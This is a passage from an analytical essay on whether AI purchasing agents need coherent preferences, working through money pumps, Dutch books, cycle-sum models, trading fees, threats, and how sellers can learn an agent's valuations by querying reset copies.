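He also solved this problem by assuming that agents accept bets at their betting quotients or on better terms. If a coherent agent has quotients of 0.6 on rain and 0.4 on no rain, and someone offers it 60 cents for each ticket, it considers the first sale fair and the second better than fair. It therefore sells both and gains the same 20 cents whether or not it rains, without being open to a sure loss.

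In a market, the trader chooses the direction of the bets, and one who wants to make money will choose the direction in which the agent loses. An incoherent agent would receive a guaranteed profit only from a trader who was generous or had made a mistake.

### A money pump, trade by trade

A sensible-looking rule can produce circular preferences. Suppose a purchasing agent compares software licences by the number of users they allow and the quality of their support. If two licences differ by fewer than 15 users, it picks the one with better support. Otherwise it picks the one that allows more users.

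- Licence A allows 100 users and has excellent support.
- Licence B allows 110 users and has good support.
- Licence C allows 120 users and has poor support.

The agent prefers licence A to B and B to C, because each pair differs by only 10 users, but it prefers C to A, because they differ by 20. Suppose it would pay up to $5 to swap to any licence it prefers. A trader who owns copies of B and C charges $4 per swap.

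| Trade | Agent gives up | Agent receives | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and $4 | C | $4 |
| 2 | C and $4 | B | $8 |
| 3 | B and $4 | A | $12 |

The agent again has licence A and the trader again has B and C, but the agent has paid the trader $12. They can then repeat the cycle. *Money-Pump Arguments* gives the same kind of example, in which an academic with three job offers pays a dean $20 at each change of mind and is $60 poorer on returning to the first contract. The trader has to know the cycle and roughly what the agent will pay for each step, but doesn't need an opinion on which licence is best. An agent is safe from this kind of pump if no cycle of trades it would accept costs it money overall.

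### Seeing the pump coming

An agent that knows the trader's plan may not complete the cycle. Suppose it knows that the trader will offer these three swaps and leave as soon as the agent refuses one. It can reason backwards from the last trade, a method called backward induction. If it holds B, it will pay to swap it for A, having spent $12 in total. So when it holds C and the trader offers B, it is choosing between keeping C and ending up with A after paying another $8. It prefers C to A, so it will refuse. At the first offer, then, it is choosing between keeping A and paying $4 for C. It pays for C, which it prefers even at that price, and the money pump stops after that one trade.

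Rabinowicz (2000), in *Money Pump with Foresight*, accepts that foresight stops the standard pump but describes another that works despite foresight because the exploiter doesn't give up after a refusal. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, object that backward induction makes implausible assumptions about how rationally the agent would behave later, and look for a pump less open to this objection.

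A foresighted agent can lose money in only three steps. The trader tells the licence agent, which holds A, that it can pay $4 now to be left alone. If it doesn't pay, he will offer to exchange A for B at no charge. If it refuses that too, he will make a last offer to exchange A for C, also at no charge.

The agent again reasons backward from the last offer, where it would take C because it prefers C to A. At the offer before that, it would therefore be choosing between B now and C later, and it would take B. So if it doesn't pay, it will end up with B. It would give up to $5 to have A instead of B, so it pays the $4. It then has the licence it started with and $4 less, although it could have kept the licence and the money by refusing every offer. Foresight causes this loss, since the agent pays to protect itself from its own later choices. The scheme works only if the agent believes that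 the trader will make the later offers.

### Preferences with gaps

Even without cycles, an agent's preferences can break the conditions for having a utility function by being incomplete, which means that for some pair of options the agent neither prefers one nor is indifferent between them. Suppose a purchasing agent can't rank an accounting licence against a database licence. If it were indifferent, a $5 discount on either licence would make it prefer that one. If it is still undecided after the discount, its preferences are incomplete.

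A trader might try to exploit the gap by offering the database licence in exchange for the accounting licence, and then offering the accounting licence back with one month less to run. The agent has no preference against either swap. If it makes both, it ends up with a licence it ranks below the one it started with.

But its preferences don't require it to make either swap, and it can protect itself with a simple rule of never choosing anything it ranks below an option it has already turned down. Once it has given up the full accounting licence, it will refuse the shorter one and keep the database. The agent can follow this rule without ever acting against its preferences, as long as its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming and it can reason backwards. It must also remember what it has turned down, which an agent that starts every session afresh can't do.

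*Money-Pump Arguments* claims that pumps can support every condition of expected utility theory. For the completeness condition, this depends on whether it is fair to blame an agent for trades that its preferences allow but don't require. Pettigrew's first reply to Hedden takes a similarly strict view of credences. But an agent loses money only if it makes the trades, and an agent that follows the rule doesn't make them.

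The theorems often cited in this debate also do not show that every agent without a utility function is exploitable. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences fit an expected-utility function exactly when they satisfy completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence, but their theorem is not about trades or losses. The Dutch book theorem is about losses, but it restricts betting quotients, not preferences among goods. The complete class theorem connects expected utility with avoiding inferior strategies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences from the start. The case against cyclic preferences is much stronger, because the agent's own preferences lead it into the loss even when it looks ahead.

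An inconsistent agent suffers a sure loss only if somebody offers it the right trades. Hájek compares the mere possibility of a Dutch book to the possibility of a painful death in Venice, which only people who go to Venice face and which is hardly a reason to stay away. How much an agent should worry depends on how likely it is to meet a trader who knows its betting quotients or its preference cycle and wants to exploit them. An agent with a quotient of 0.6 on rain and 0.6 on no rain won't lose money to a Dutch book unless somebody offers it both tickets.

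## One model of both losses and the limit that coherence sets

One model can describe both a sale at the buyer's full valuation and a money pump, because each is a series of trades that the agent accepts. The model needs a list of the things the agent might hold and the prices at which the agent will swap one for another.

### Holdings and swap prices

In this model, each point is a holding, meaning whatever the agent has apart from money. For a purchasing agent, the points might be "no licence", "licence A" and "licence C". Each possible swap is an arrow, labelled with the most the agent will pay to make it. If the agent has no licence and would pay up to $60 for A, the arrow from "no licence" to A is labelled 60. The label is negative if the agent will make the swap only for a payment. If it would give up A for no less than $60, the arrow from A back to "no licence" is labelled −60.

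These labels record the agent's acceptance rule, so they describe what it will do whether or not its preferences make sense. A cycle sum is the total of the labels along a route that ends where it began. It equals the net amount the agent pays over those swaps if the trader charges the most the agent will accept each time. In the earlier money pump, the agent would pay up to $5 for each swap from A to C, C to B and B to A, so the cycle sum was $15. The trader charged $4 per swap and took $12.

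Dutch books fit the same model if the holdings are tickets. The earlier agent paid $60 and $50 for its two tickets on a vendor's fees. Once the result is known, it collects $100 and again holds no tickets, so its cycle sum is 60 + 50 − 100, or $10. Ellerman (2003), in *Towards an Arbitrage Interpretation of Optimization Theory*, likewise treats a Dutch book as a case of arbitrage, or making a safe profit from inconsistent prices. A round of bets takes longer than a round of swaps because it ends only when the event is settled, but a trader can sell many pairs of tickets at once.

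### When one set of dollar values fits

Suppose the agent attaches a fixed dollar value *u*(*x*) to each holding *x*. The most it will pay to move from *x* to *y* is then *u*(*y*) − *u*(*x*). If it goes on from *y* to *z*, the value of *y* cancels:

[*u*(*y*) − *u*(*x*)] + [*u*(*z*) − *u*(*y*)] = *u*(*z*) − *u*(*x*).

The same happens on longer routes, so only the first and last holdings matter. If a route returns to its start, those two holdings are identical and the cycle sum is zero.

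The converse also holds. If every cycle sum is zero, anyone can work out the values from the labels by giving "no licence" a value of 0 and adding up the labels along any route from there to each other holding. All routes to a holding give the same total, because otherwise going out by one route and back by another would give a nonzero cycle sum. A single set of dollar values therefore fits an agent's swap prices if and only if every cycle sum is zero. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) apply this argument to the prices a language model states on a person's behalf in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*.

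The result is much older. Ellerman traces it to the economist Augustin Cournot, who stated in 1838 that a single list of prices can explain exchange rates only if the rates multiply to one around any circle of commodities. Gustav Kirchhoff's 1847 law that the voltages around any closed loop of a circuit add up to zero has the same form.

Fixed dollar values are a stronger requirement than coherence. A coherent agent has a utility function, but what it will pay for a licence may depend on how much money it has. Suppose an agent with $500 would pay at most $60 for A or, if it already had A, at most $40 to upgrade to C. After paying $60 for A, it has $440 and would pay at most $38 for the upgrade. So with $500 and no licence, it would pay at most $98 for C outright, although the two prices at $500 add up to $100.

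Nobody can pump this agent, because each trade it accepts leaves it at least as well off by its utility function, and ending up with the same licence and less money would leave it worse off. The mismatch comes from measuring both prices at the same level of wealth. Ford and colleagues acknowledge that their dollar model excludes such wealth effects and cases where the buyer reaches a budget limit. Fixed dollar values are usually a good approximation when purchases are small compared with the agent's account.

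### Why negative sums are safe

A trader can pump an agent exactly when some cycle sum is positive. The trader charges slightly less than each label in that cycle and finishes the round with a profit. If no cycle sum is positive, no series of swaps can return the agent to its starting point with less money, because any such series breaks up into simple cycles, and the agent loses no money overall on any of them.

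A coherent agent can't lose money around a cycle because all its cycle sums are zero, but an agent with negative cycle sums can't either. For example, an agent that will pay $40 to upgrade from A to C and demands $50 to go back has a cycle sum of −$10, so a trader who took it round the cycle would lose $10. An agent with incomplete preferences behaves like this if it insists on being paid before it swaps between options it can't rank.

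No set of dollar values reproduces both of these prices, since an upgrade worth $40 in one direction should cost $40 to reverse. But a set of values can still limit what the agent will pay. *Interval Orders with Two Interval Lengths* (Boyadzhiyska, Isaak and Trenk, 2017) proves a standard theorem about networks of labelled arrows. With the signs reversed to suit swap prices, the theorem is that no cycle sum is positive if and only if there are values *u* such that the label on every swap from *x* to *y* is at most *u*(*y*) − *u*(*x*).

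The proof constructs the values by letting *u*(*y*) be the largest total of labels on any route that ends at *y*. A largest total exists because going round a cycle never increases the total. Any route to *x* followed by the swap from *x* to *y* is a route to *y*, so *u*(*y*) is at least *u*(*x*) plus the label on that swap, as the theorem requires. Conversely, if such values exist, each label is at most the change in value across its swap. These changes sum to zero round any closed route, so no cycle sum can be more than zero.

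An agent with some negative sums and no positive ones is therefore incoherent by the strict definition but can't be pumped. Its inconsistency makes it miss good deals. Suppose a trader offers $45 to swap C for A and will then swap C back for $38. An agent that valued the difference at exactly $40 would accept both offers and make $7, while the agent that demands $50 would refuse the first offer and make nothing.

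### The most a seller can take

The values in this theorem also limit what a fully informed seller can collect. Over any series of swaps from *x* to *y*, the agent pays at most *u*(*y*) − *u*(*x*). The seller can therefore take no more than the difference in value between the agent's present holding and the holding it values most. After that, the seller can make the agent pay again only by first moving it to a holding it values less, and the agent will demand at least as much for that move as it will pay to move back.

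An agent with a positive cycle has no such limit. The seller can collect the cycle sum every round until the agent runs out of money or something else stops the trading.

An agent starts with $500 and no licence. It values licence A at $60 and licence C at $100, and each costs the seller $40 to supply. A seller who knows these valuations will sell C for $100, because that earns $60, while selling A for $60 would earn only $20. The agent then has C and $400. If it is coherent, it will pay at most $40 to swap A for C and demand at least $40 to swap back, so the seller can take nothing more from it.

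Now suppose the agent still pays $40 to swap A for C but accepts $30 to swap C for A. After selling C, the seller trades A and $30 for C, then trades C back for A and $40. The agent ends up with the same licence as before and $10 less. The seller needs a copy of A but gets it back at the end of every round and can reuse it.

Six rounds earn the seller $60, as much as the original sale did. Forty rounds take the remaining $400. The table shows the results, counting C as worth $100 to the agent.

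| What happens | Seller's profit | Agent's cash at the end | Change in the agent's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent agent buys C for $100 | $60 | $400 | $0 |
| Sale, then six rounds of the $10 cycle | $120 | $340 | −$60 |
| Sale, then forty rounds of the $10 cycle | $460 | $0 | −$400 |
| Sale only, because each transfer costs the seller $10 | $50 | $400 | $0 |

If trading is free, the size of the inconsistency affects only how long the seller needs to take all the agent's money. An agent that accepted $39 to swap back would lose $1 a round, and its account would still be empty after 400 rounds.

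### How trading costs stop a pump

The last row of the table assumes that the seller pays $10 to register each transfer. A round of the cycle brings in $10, but its two transfers cost $20, so the seller has no reason to start. The sale of C involves only one transfer, so its profit drops from $60 to $50. A modest fee can therefore make the pump unprofitable while leaving most of the profit from knowing the agent's valuation.

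A cycle of *k* swaps is profitable only if its sum is greater than *k* times the fee, so longer cycles need larger inconsistencies. The result is the same whether the seller or the agent pays the fee, as long as the agent subtracts the fee from what it will pay.

A fee too small to stop the pump can still use up most of the money the agent loses. At $4 per transfer, the seller would earn $2 per round, or $80 over forty rounds. The agent would still lose $400, with the other $320 going to fees.

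### Pumps in a fixed record of purchases

A seller may not be able to repeat a cycle at will. *Revealed preference with optimal transport* (Lanier, Polisson and Quah, 2026) measures how much someone could make from a fixed list of purchases. In the paper's example, a consumer buys one unit of the first good at $1 and two units of the second at $2 each. Later the prices are reversed, and the consumer buys two of the first and one of the second. Each basket costs $5, but would have cost $4 if the consumer had bought them in the opposite order. A trader who knows these plans can sell the consumer each basket on the day they want it, while buying the baskets in the cheaper order. The trader makes $2 and ends up with no extra stock.

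Lanier and colleagues prove that the most a trader can make this way equals the least value the consumer could have wasted. Under a given dollar utility function, the waste on each purchase is how much less the consumer gained, after paying, than the most it could have gained at those prices. They choose the function that minimizes the total waste. This minimum is zero exactly when a single dollar utility function fits every purchase, so the potential profit measures how far the choices are from fitting one.

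This loss is an overpayment compared with a cheaper way of buying the same goods, so the consumer isn't necessarily worse off than before it traded. Even a consumer whose choices fit a utility function can overpay in this sense if that function doesn't assign fixed dollar values. But if the trader must never lose money in any period, it can exploit only consumers whose choices fit no utility function.

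The trader doesn't need to predict each purchase either. If prices and purchases follow a stable random pattern, a trader who knows only how often each price and each basket occurs can, in the long run, earn as much per period as one who foresees the whole sequence.

### Selling in two steps

An inconsistent agent can overpay even if nobody leads it through a cycle of trades. Suppose the agent would pay $60 for A and $100 for C bought outright, as before, but would pay $55 to trade A in for C. The seller can sell it A for $60 and then make the trade for $55. The agent ends up with C but has paid $115 instead of the $100 it would have paid in a direct sale. If the seller can reuse the returned copy of A, its profit rises from $60 to $75.

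The agent's valuation of C is no longer clear. It is $100 judging by a direct offer, and $115 judging by the route through A. If the agent were coherent, every route to C would add up to the same total. Because the totals differ, the seller also has to know the prices of the intermediate steps, and will choose the most expensive route. Ford and colleagues test language models for this kind of inconsistency by comparing a direct price with the sum of the prices along a route.

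If the agent would sell C back for $100, the seller can repeat the whole process and make $15 a round. If the agent demands at least $120 for C, and is just as cautious in its other prices for swapping back, there is no positive cycle and no pump, but the seller still keeps the extra $15 from the first trip.

Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, developed a method for ranking things like films and web pages. It starts with a set of pairwise comparisons, each a number that changes sign when the pair is reversed. A least-squares fit splits these numbers into a part that one score per item can explain and a cyclic part, as when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. If the cyclic part is large, no single ranking represents the data well.

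The method gives A a value of $55 and C a value of $105 for the agent that would buy or sell back at $60, $55 and $100. These values leave $5 unexplained on each of the three swaps, from no licence to A, from A to C and from C back to no licence. The seller's $115 from the two-step sale therefore consists of the $105 rise in value from no licence to C and the unexplained $5 from each of the two swaps. The seller can collect the $105 only once unless it pays the agent to give up C, but it can gain the $15 on every full round of three swaps.

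### When a coherent agent's beliefs are wrong

The limit on a coherent agent's payments depends on the agent's own values. Those values may be too high, as they were for the licence buyer that overestimated its project's chances of success.

Suppose an agent with $500 has a betting quotient of 0.6 on the vendor's fees rising and 0.4 on their not rising. Somebody who has studied the vendor's accounts knows that the true chance of a rise is 30 per cent, and offers the agent tickets that pay $100 if fees rise, at $60 each. The agent considers the price fair and buys eight for $480. The tickets are worth $240 on average, so the agent's expected loss is $240, four times the seller's profit on the licence. Yet there is no positive cycle, because by its own values the agent has exchanged $480 in cash for $480 in tickets.

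This differs from a pump because the agent may win, collecting $800 if fees rise. The other side therefore takes a risk, which averages out only over many separate bets. By then, the agent might notice that events it rated at 60 per cent were happening 30 per cent of the time, and correct its beliefs. But it could remain coherent without correcting them if it regarded the events as unrelated.

An agent can also learn from evidence coherently and still be exploitable. Catonini and Lanzani (2022), in *A Dutch-book trap for misspecification*, study agents that update their beliefs by Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, but may have a wrong model of how the evidence arises. They prove that updating this way, even with the wrong probabilities for the evidence, protects an agent from bets that can never leave it better off and sometimes leave it worse off, provided it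 never believes in something the evidence has ruled out. But a wrong model can still lead the agent to accept a set of bets whose average return is not positive in any state of the world and is negative in at least one. To be safe from these bets too, it needs the correct model.

In the main example, a man called Larry wants to watch fireworks, which will be in the square, the marina or the park. A different bus goes to each place. Larry takes the first bus that comes, which is equally likely to be any of the three wherever the fireworks are. If he ends up in the wrong place, he is 75 per cent confident that the previous bus would have taken him to the right one. A bookmaker then offers him a bet that pays him 9 if he is right and costs him 10 if the fireworks are in the third place.

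By Larry's beliefs, the bet is worth 0.75 × 9 − 0.25 × 10 = 4.25, so he accepts. But wherever the fireworks are, three outcomes are equally likely: he finds them and doesn't bet, he wins 9, or he loses 10. On average he loses a third of a unit. The bookmaker needs to know how the buses run, but not where the fireworks are.

Catonini and Lanzani also give a commercial example. A start-up judges its quality by whether it reaches a series of milestones. Each result tends to repeat the one before, but the start-up treats the results as independent evidence and so gives too much weight to runs of the same result. After a success, two failures and another success, it thinks it is equally likely to be good or bad, and it accepts an investor's offer to buy the firm for slightly more than that belief implies. After four successes, it is about 94 per cent sure that it is good, and it accepts cheap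 credit that gives the investor half the firm if it turns out to be bad. Across the two possible deals, the start-up loses on average whether it is good or bad.

Adding up the bets in advance would not necessarily protect such an agent, though it would protect the buyer of the two fee tickets. The agent would still calculate from its wrong model that it will gain in at least one state of the world. Catonini and Lanzani show that a bookmaker whose own model is slightly wrong can still profit, provided that the agent's disagreement with that model is large enough compared with the model's error.

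Coherent agents can also lose as a group. Suppose a firm runs two purchasing agents, one with a quotient of 0.6 on a fee rise and the other with 0.4. A trader can sell a $100 ticket to the first for $60 and buy an identical ticket from the second for $40, making $20 whatever happens. Each trade was fair by that agent's own quotient, but the firm has lost $20. Ellerman points out that bookmakers can make a living from such differences even if every customer is coherent. Two copies of one agent could cause the same loss if they had seen different information.

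### Threats

The limit also holds only if an agent that refuses an offer stays where it was. A threat breaks this condition by making the agent worse off if it refuses.

Suppose the seller has obtained the firm's customer records. It offers licence C for $300 and threatens to publish the records if the agent refuses, which would cost the firm $200. Accepting would also leave the firm $200 worse off, because it would pay $300 for a licence worth $100. A coherent agent will therefore pay any price up to $300. This matches the earlier formula for the highest price a seller can charge, *v* − *o*, where the valuation *v* is 100 and the outside option *o* is now −200.

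The seller's profit is $260 instead of $60, and the agent is $200 worse off than if it had never met the seller. The agent has suffered a sure loss even though its preferences are consistent. The seller can also keep the records and threaten again to publish them. If the agent considers only the current threat, it will pay its last $200.

A coherent agent that looks ahead does better. If it knows that the seller will make this second threat, it can foresee that it would then pay $200 to keep the records private. A payment now would therefore leave it no better off than if the seller had published them at once, so it will pay nothing extra now to prevent publication. An agent that refuses every demand is left with the worst outcome the seller can impose, and an agent that foresees all the demands will never accept a plan that leaves it worse off than that. Coherence with foresight still limits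 the seller, but the limit is now the difference in value between that worst outcome and the best holding. In this example, it rises from $100 to $300.

The agent also has to believe that the seller would publish the records if it refused. It has reason to doubt this, because publishing would then earn the seller nothing and might expose the seller to prosecution.

### Whether incoherence adds much

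In the model, incoherence can greatly increase what an informed seller can take from an agent. The second premise of the case against coherence, that incoherence adds little to this amount, is therefore false as a general claim. A seller can make $60 from the coherent agent, which has $500, and $460 from an agent that differs only in accepting $30 instead of $40 for a single swap. With free trading and enough rounds, even a $1 inconsistency produces the same result.

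Coherent agents can lose through wrong beliefs and threats, so coherence offers less protection than the simple limit suggests. These losses don't support the premise, though, because an incoherent agent can also have wrong beliefs and receive threats, and its positive cycles are an additional source of loss.

The premise can still be true in particular circumstances. If a seller can complete *n* rounds of a cycle with *k* swaps, a sum of *S* and a fee of *f* per swap, the cycle adds

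*n*(*S* − *kf*)

to its profit, as long as the agent's money lasts. This is small if the fee uses up most of the cycle sum or if the seller gets only a few rounds. It is also small if the agent has little money left after the sale. An agent sent out with $110 to buy licence C would have $10 left after paying $100, so the pump could take only a sixth of what the seller had already made.

A defender of the premise therefore has to make a claim about actual agents and markets, such as that agents' positive cycles are too small to cover the cost of trading. Inconsistency alone does not refute that claim, because a seller cannot pump money from an inconsistent agent whose cycle sums are all zero or negative.

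## What a seller learns by querying copies of an agent

A seller has to find out which offers an agent accepts before charging the agent its full valuation or leading it round a positive cycle. The seller can do this quickly by offering prices to an offline copy of the agent, resetting the copy after each answer, and choosing each new price to split the remaining possibilities in half.

### One price in seven answers

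Suppose the seller knows only that the agent's maximum price for a licence is a whole number of dollars from $0 to $127. If that maximum is $100, the search runs as follows.

| Offer | Answer | Limits still possible |
|---|---|---|
| $64 | Accepts | $64 to $127 |
| $96 | Accepts | $96 to $127 |
| $112 | Refuses | $96 to $111 |
| $104 | Refuses | $96 to $103 |
| $100 | Accepts | $100 to $103 |
| $102 | Refuses | $100 or $101 |
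| $101 | Refuses | $100 |

Seven yes-or-no answers are just enough to distinguish the 2⁷ = 128 possible limits, so no procedure can guarantee finding the limit with fewer. Each further answer halves the remaining range, so finding the limit to the nearest cent would take only 14 answers.

The method assumes that if an agent accepts one price, it also accepts every lower one. An agent that took a very low price as a sign of a faulty product might refuse the licence at $20 and buy it at $60. If an agent's answers followed no pattern, the seller would have to try all 128 prices.

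### Why a coherent agent is cheaper to map

If a coherent agent values each of 20 goods at between $0 and $127, the seller needs 7 answers per good, or 140 in total, to learn what the agent will pay for each. The seller can then work out the agent's swap prices without asking about them. For example, if the agent values licence A at $60 and licence C at $100, it will pay $40 to swap A for C, at least when purchases are small compared with its account.

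An agent without this consistency could have a separate price for every swap. Among 20 goods there are 20 × 19 = 380 swaps, counting A for C and C for A separately. If each price is a whole-dollar amount between −$127 and $127, it has 255 possible values, and the seller needs eight answers to find it. The seller then needs 380 × 8 = 3,040 answers for the swaps, in addition to the 140 for buying each good outright. The gap between this agent and a consistent one widens as the number of goods grows.

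| Number of goods | Answers for a coherent agent, swaps included | Answers for the swaps alone without consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14 | 16 |
| 20 | 140 | 3,040 |
| 100 | 700 | 79,200 |

A seller can't assume that an agent is coherent, but can check with fairly few queries. If the seller predicts from the 140 answers that the agent will pay up to $40 for a swap, it can offer the swap at $40 and at $41. The prediction is right if the agent accepts the first offer and refuses the second. Checking all 380 swaps takes 760 answers, but a sample may be enough. If a tenth of the predictions were wrong, 30 checks chosen at random would all succeed only about 4 per cent of the time.

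A failed check means more work for the seller, but it may also reveal an opportunity, such as the two-step sale in which the agent paid $115 for a licence it would have bought directly for $100. A seller looking for a money pump also doesn't need to map all the agent's prices. Sixteen answers give the agent's prices for swapping A for C and C for A, and the seller can stop at the first cycle of swaps whose prices add up to more than zero. That search might be short for some existing models, since Ford and colleagues found that the prices six language models gave for single items often failed to predict their swap prices.

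Premise 3 of the case against coherence was that copies reveal a coherent agent's choices as easily as an incoherent one's. By these counts the premise is true and even understated, because a coherent agent takes fewer queries to map. The difference may not matter much in practice. Ford and colleagues put 4,500 queries to each of their six models for a single study, which is more than a seller would need to map either kind of agent with 20 goods and consistent answers to repeated offers. A seller with only one licence to sell needs seven answers from either kind.

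### Random answers and bundles

Language models may answer the same question differently each time. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues repeatedly asked models which of two outcomes they preferred, swapped the order of the options, and counted the answers. Ford and colleagues asked each question 15 times.

Suppose a copy gives the wrong answer one time in ten. Seven single answers will all be right 48 per cent of the time. If the seller makes each offer five times and uses the majority answer, the chance that all seven majority answers are right rises to 94 per cent. This takes 35 answers per good, or 700 for the coherent agent with 20 goods.

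Errors are likely to be most common near the agent's limit. Mazeika and colleagues treat the value of each option as a random draw from a bell curve, so a choice between two options with nearly the same average value is close to a coin toss. Such an agent has no exact limit, so a seller would look for the price with the highest expected profit. If copies accept the $40 licence at $95 in 95 per cent of trials and at $100 in half of them, the seller expects $52.25 from asking $95 and $30 from asking $100. The seller will prefer $95, so the agent saves $5 because its choices are random.

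Mazeika and colleagues also had too many pairs to ask about them all, since their 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs. They started with a random selection of pairs, fitted a utility to each outcome, and then chose further pairs whose fitted utilities were close and whose outcomes had appeared in few comparisons. For the same number of queries, this gave more accurate results than choosing pairs at random. The method relies on coherence, because the fitted utilities have to predict the answers for pairs that nobody has asked about. If a model's choices were perfectly consistent, fewer than 4,000 comparisons would be enough to rank all 500 outcomes, since each comparison could halve the range of places where a new outcome might belong in the ranking.

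The values of bundles are harder to learn, because twenty goods can form 2²⁰ bundles (1,048,576, including the empty one) and coherence does not determine the value of one bundle from the values of others. An agent that values an accounting licence at $60 and a database at $50 could coherently value the pair at $60 because they do the same job, or at $200 because they work together. If bundles can be worth up to $2,540, the sum of the highest single values, a seller would need 12 answers for each bundle, or more than 12 million in total.

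The seller can avoid most of this work if it knows something about the agent's preferences beyond their coherence. If the value of a bundle is the sum of the values of its goods, the original 140 answers are enough to price every bundle. If goods affect one another's value only in pairs, the seller has to learn 210 values, one for each good and one for each pair. A seller with one particular bundle to offer needs only 12 answers to find its price.

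### What the theorems prove

Economists have long studied how to infer preferences from purchases, under the name "revealed preference". Most of this work is about finding a utility function that explains past purchases. Zadimoghaddam and Roth (2012), in *Efficiently Learning from Revealed Preference*, study the harder problem of predicting what the buyer will do next. A seller who wants to set prices has to solve this problem.

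*Learning Economic Parameters from Revealed Preferences* (Balcan, Daniely and colleagues, 2014) reports a proof by Eyal Beigman and Rakesh Vohra that no finite number of observations is enough for a seller to learn a buyer's preferences if the seller assumes only that the buyer's utility never falls as it gets more of a good and that it has diminishing returns. Too many different utility functions fit the same purchases. Learning becomes possible when the form of the utility function is restricted.

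Balcan and colleagues count the queries needed to learn four such forms. In their model, the learner sets a budget and a price for each good, then sees which basket the buyer chooses. Here *d* is the number of goods and *n* is the number of bits needed to write each parameter of the utility function.

| Form of utility | Meaning | Queries needed to learn it exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Each unit of a good adds a fixed amount | Proportional to *nd* |
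| Piecewise linear | The amount added falls in steps, with at most *κ* steps per good | Proportional to *nκd* |
| Constant elasticity of substitution | The buyer shifts smoothly between goods as prices change | Two |
| Leontief | The buyer needs goods in fixed proportions | One |

The linear case uses the same halving method. Suppose an agent gets three times as much utility from a unit of A as from a unit of B. The learner sets the price of B at 1, makes all other goods very expensive, and gives the agent a budget that buys only a little of A or B. The agent buys A if A costs less than 3 and B if A costs more than 3, so the learner can close in on 3 by repeatedly halving the range of possible values. Repeating this for every good takes a number of queries proportional to *nd*. With seven binary digits and 20 goods, *nd* is 140, as in the earlier example, although the theorem leaves out a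 constant factor.

The last two forms need so few queries because the basket an agent buys reveals more than a yes-or-no answer. Suppose an agent needs server and user licences in fixed proportions. If both cost 1 per unit and the agent spends a budget of 0.5 on 0.1 units of server licence and 0.4 units of user licence, the learner knows from this one query that the agent wants four units of user licence for every unit of server licence.

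These results concern relative values. Doubling every number in a utility function would not change any basket, so the seller can't tell from the baskets how many dollars a good is worth to the agent. If utility is linear in both goods and money, the seller can work this out by finding the agent's dollar limit for one good, which takes seven more answers in the earlier example.

Balcan and colleagues also consider a learner who can't choose the prices and only watches purchases. For linear utility, the number of observations needed is roughly proportional to *d*/*ε*, where *ε* is the share of purchases that the learner may predict wrongly, so halving this error rate takes about twice as many observations. One advantage of a copy over a record of past sales is that the seller can choose the offers, and can then halve the uncertainty about every price with one more answer per good.

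Their theory also allows for some inconsistency. If a buyer usually follows a linear utility function but sometimes departs from it, a learner can still come within *ε* of the error rate of the best linear function. However, the known bound on the number of observations rises from about *d*/*ε* to about *d*/*ε*², a hundredfold increase at an error margin of 1 per cent. The departures also remain as errors in the learner's predictions, so a coherent agent is again easier to learn.

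### Why a live buyer hides its valuation

A seller could try the halving method on the live agent, but a buyer that expects to meet the seller again has a reason to refuse good offers, because revealing a high valuation leads to high prices from then on. Economists call this the ratchet effect.

Suppose a purchasing agent needs a licence in each of two years and values it at $100 a year. The seller thinks the agent's valuation could be either $100 or $50, and offers the first year's licence at $90. If the agent accepts, the seller learns that its valuation is $100 and charges $100 in the second year, so the agent gains $10 in total. If the agent refuses, the seller concludes that its valuation is $50 and charges $50 in the second year, so the agent gains $50 and does better by refusing. To persuade it to buy in the first year, the seller would have to cut the price to $50, but an agent with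 the lower valuation would accept that price too, so the seller would learn nothing.

*Contract Renegotiation and Coasian Dynamics* (Hart and Tirole, 1988) analyses long relationships of this kind, in which trade gradually reveals the buyer's valuation and the seller may be unable to promise not to use what it learns. Laffont and Tirole (1988) find a similar effect when a principal, such as a regulator, sets terms for an agent whose ability it doesn't know. No first-period scheme can get agents of every ability to reveal their ability through their choices.

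The effect can cost a seller nearly all its revenue. Devanur, Peres and Sivan (2014), in *Perfect Bayesian Equilibria in Repeated Sales*, describe a seller who offers the same buyer a fresh fish every day. The buyer's valuation never changes, and the seller knows only the range it comes from. Hart and Tirole, and separately Klaus Schmidt, had already shown that a seller who can't commit to future prices charges the lowest possible valuation on all but the last few days.

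If valuations are spread evenly from $0 to $100, a seller who could commit to charging $50 every day would earn an average of $2,500 over 100 days. Without commitment, the seller's revenue stays below a fixed amount, no matter how many days there are. Devanur and colleagues show that a seller who promises never to raise the price after a purchase would earn roughly $700. A seller who already knew the valuation and charged it every day would earn $5,000 on average.

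Learning algorithms have the same problem. *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed, 2013) studies automated sales of advertising space, where one buyer may make thousands of purchases a day. A standard pricing algorithm tries different prices and settles on whichever earned the most. A buyer that knows this can refuse all but very low prices until the algorithm settles on one of them.

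Amin and colleagues define the seller's loss as the difference between what it earns and what it would have earned from a buyer that accepted every price up to its valuation. If the buyer values later purchases as much as earlier ones, then for any pricing algorithm there is some valuation at which this loss averages at least a twelfth of the highest possible valuation per sale. With valuations up to $100, that is more than $8 a sale, and the average doesn't shrink as the number of sales grows.

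Sellers do better against impatient buyers, who lose more by waiting for a lower price. *Monotone*, one of Amin and colleagues' algorithms, starts at the highest price and cuts it by a fixed percentage after each refusal. The buyer does best to refuse for a while and then accept every time, and a more impatient buyer starts accepting sooner. *Revenue Optimization in Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (2014) improves on this with an algorithm designed to deter buyers from refusing prices below their valuations, but this algorithm also requires the buyer to discount the future.

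### What a reset changes

A buyer has no incentive to hide its valuation if the seller faces a new buyer each time. Amin and colleagues point out that earlier studies of price learning assumed this, so no buyer in them could gain by refusing a good price. A reset copy is in much the same position as a new buyer, except that its valuation is the one the seller wants to know. It can't notice that offers of $64, $96 and $112 form a search, and it can't build on earlier refusals because it has made none. If it judges each offer as a single sale, it will accept any price below its limit.

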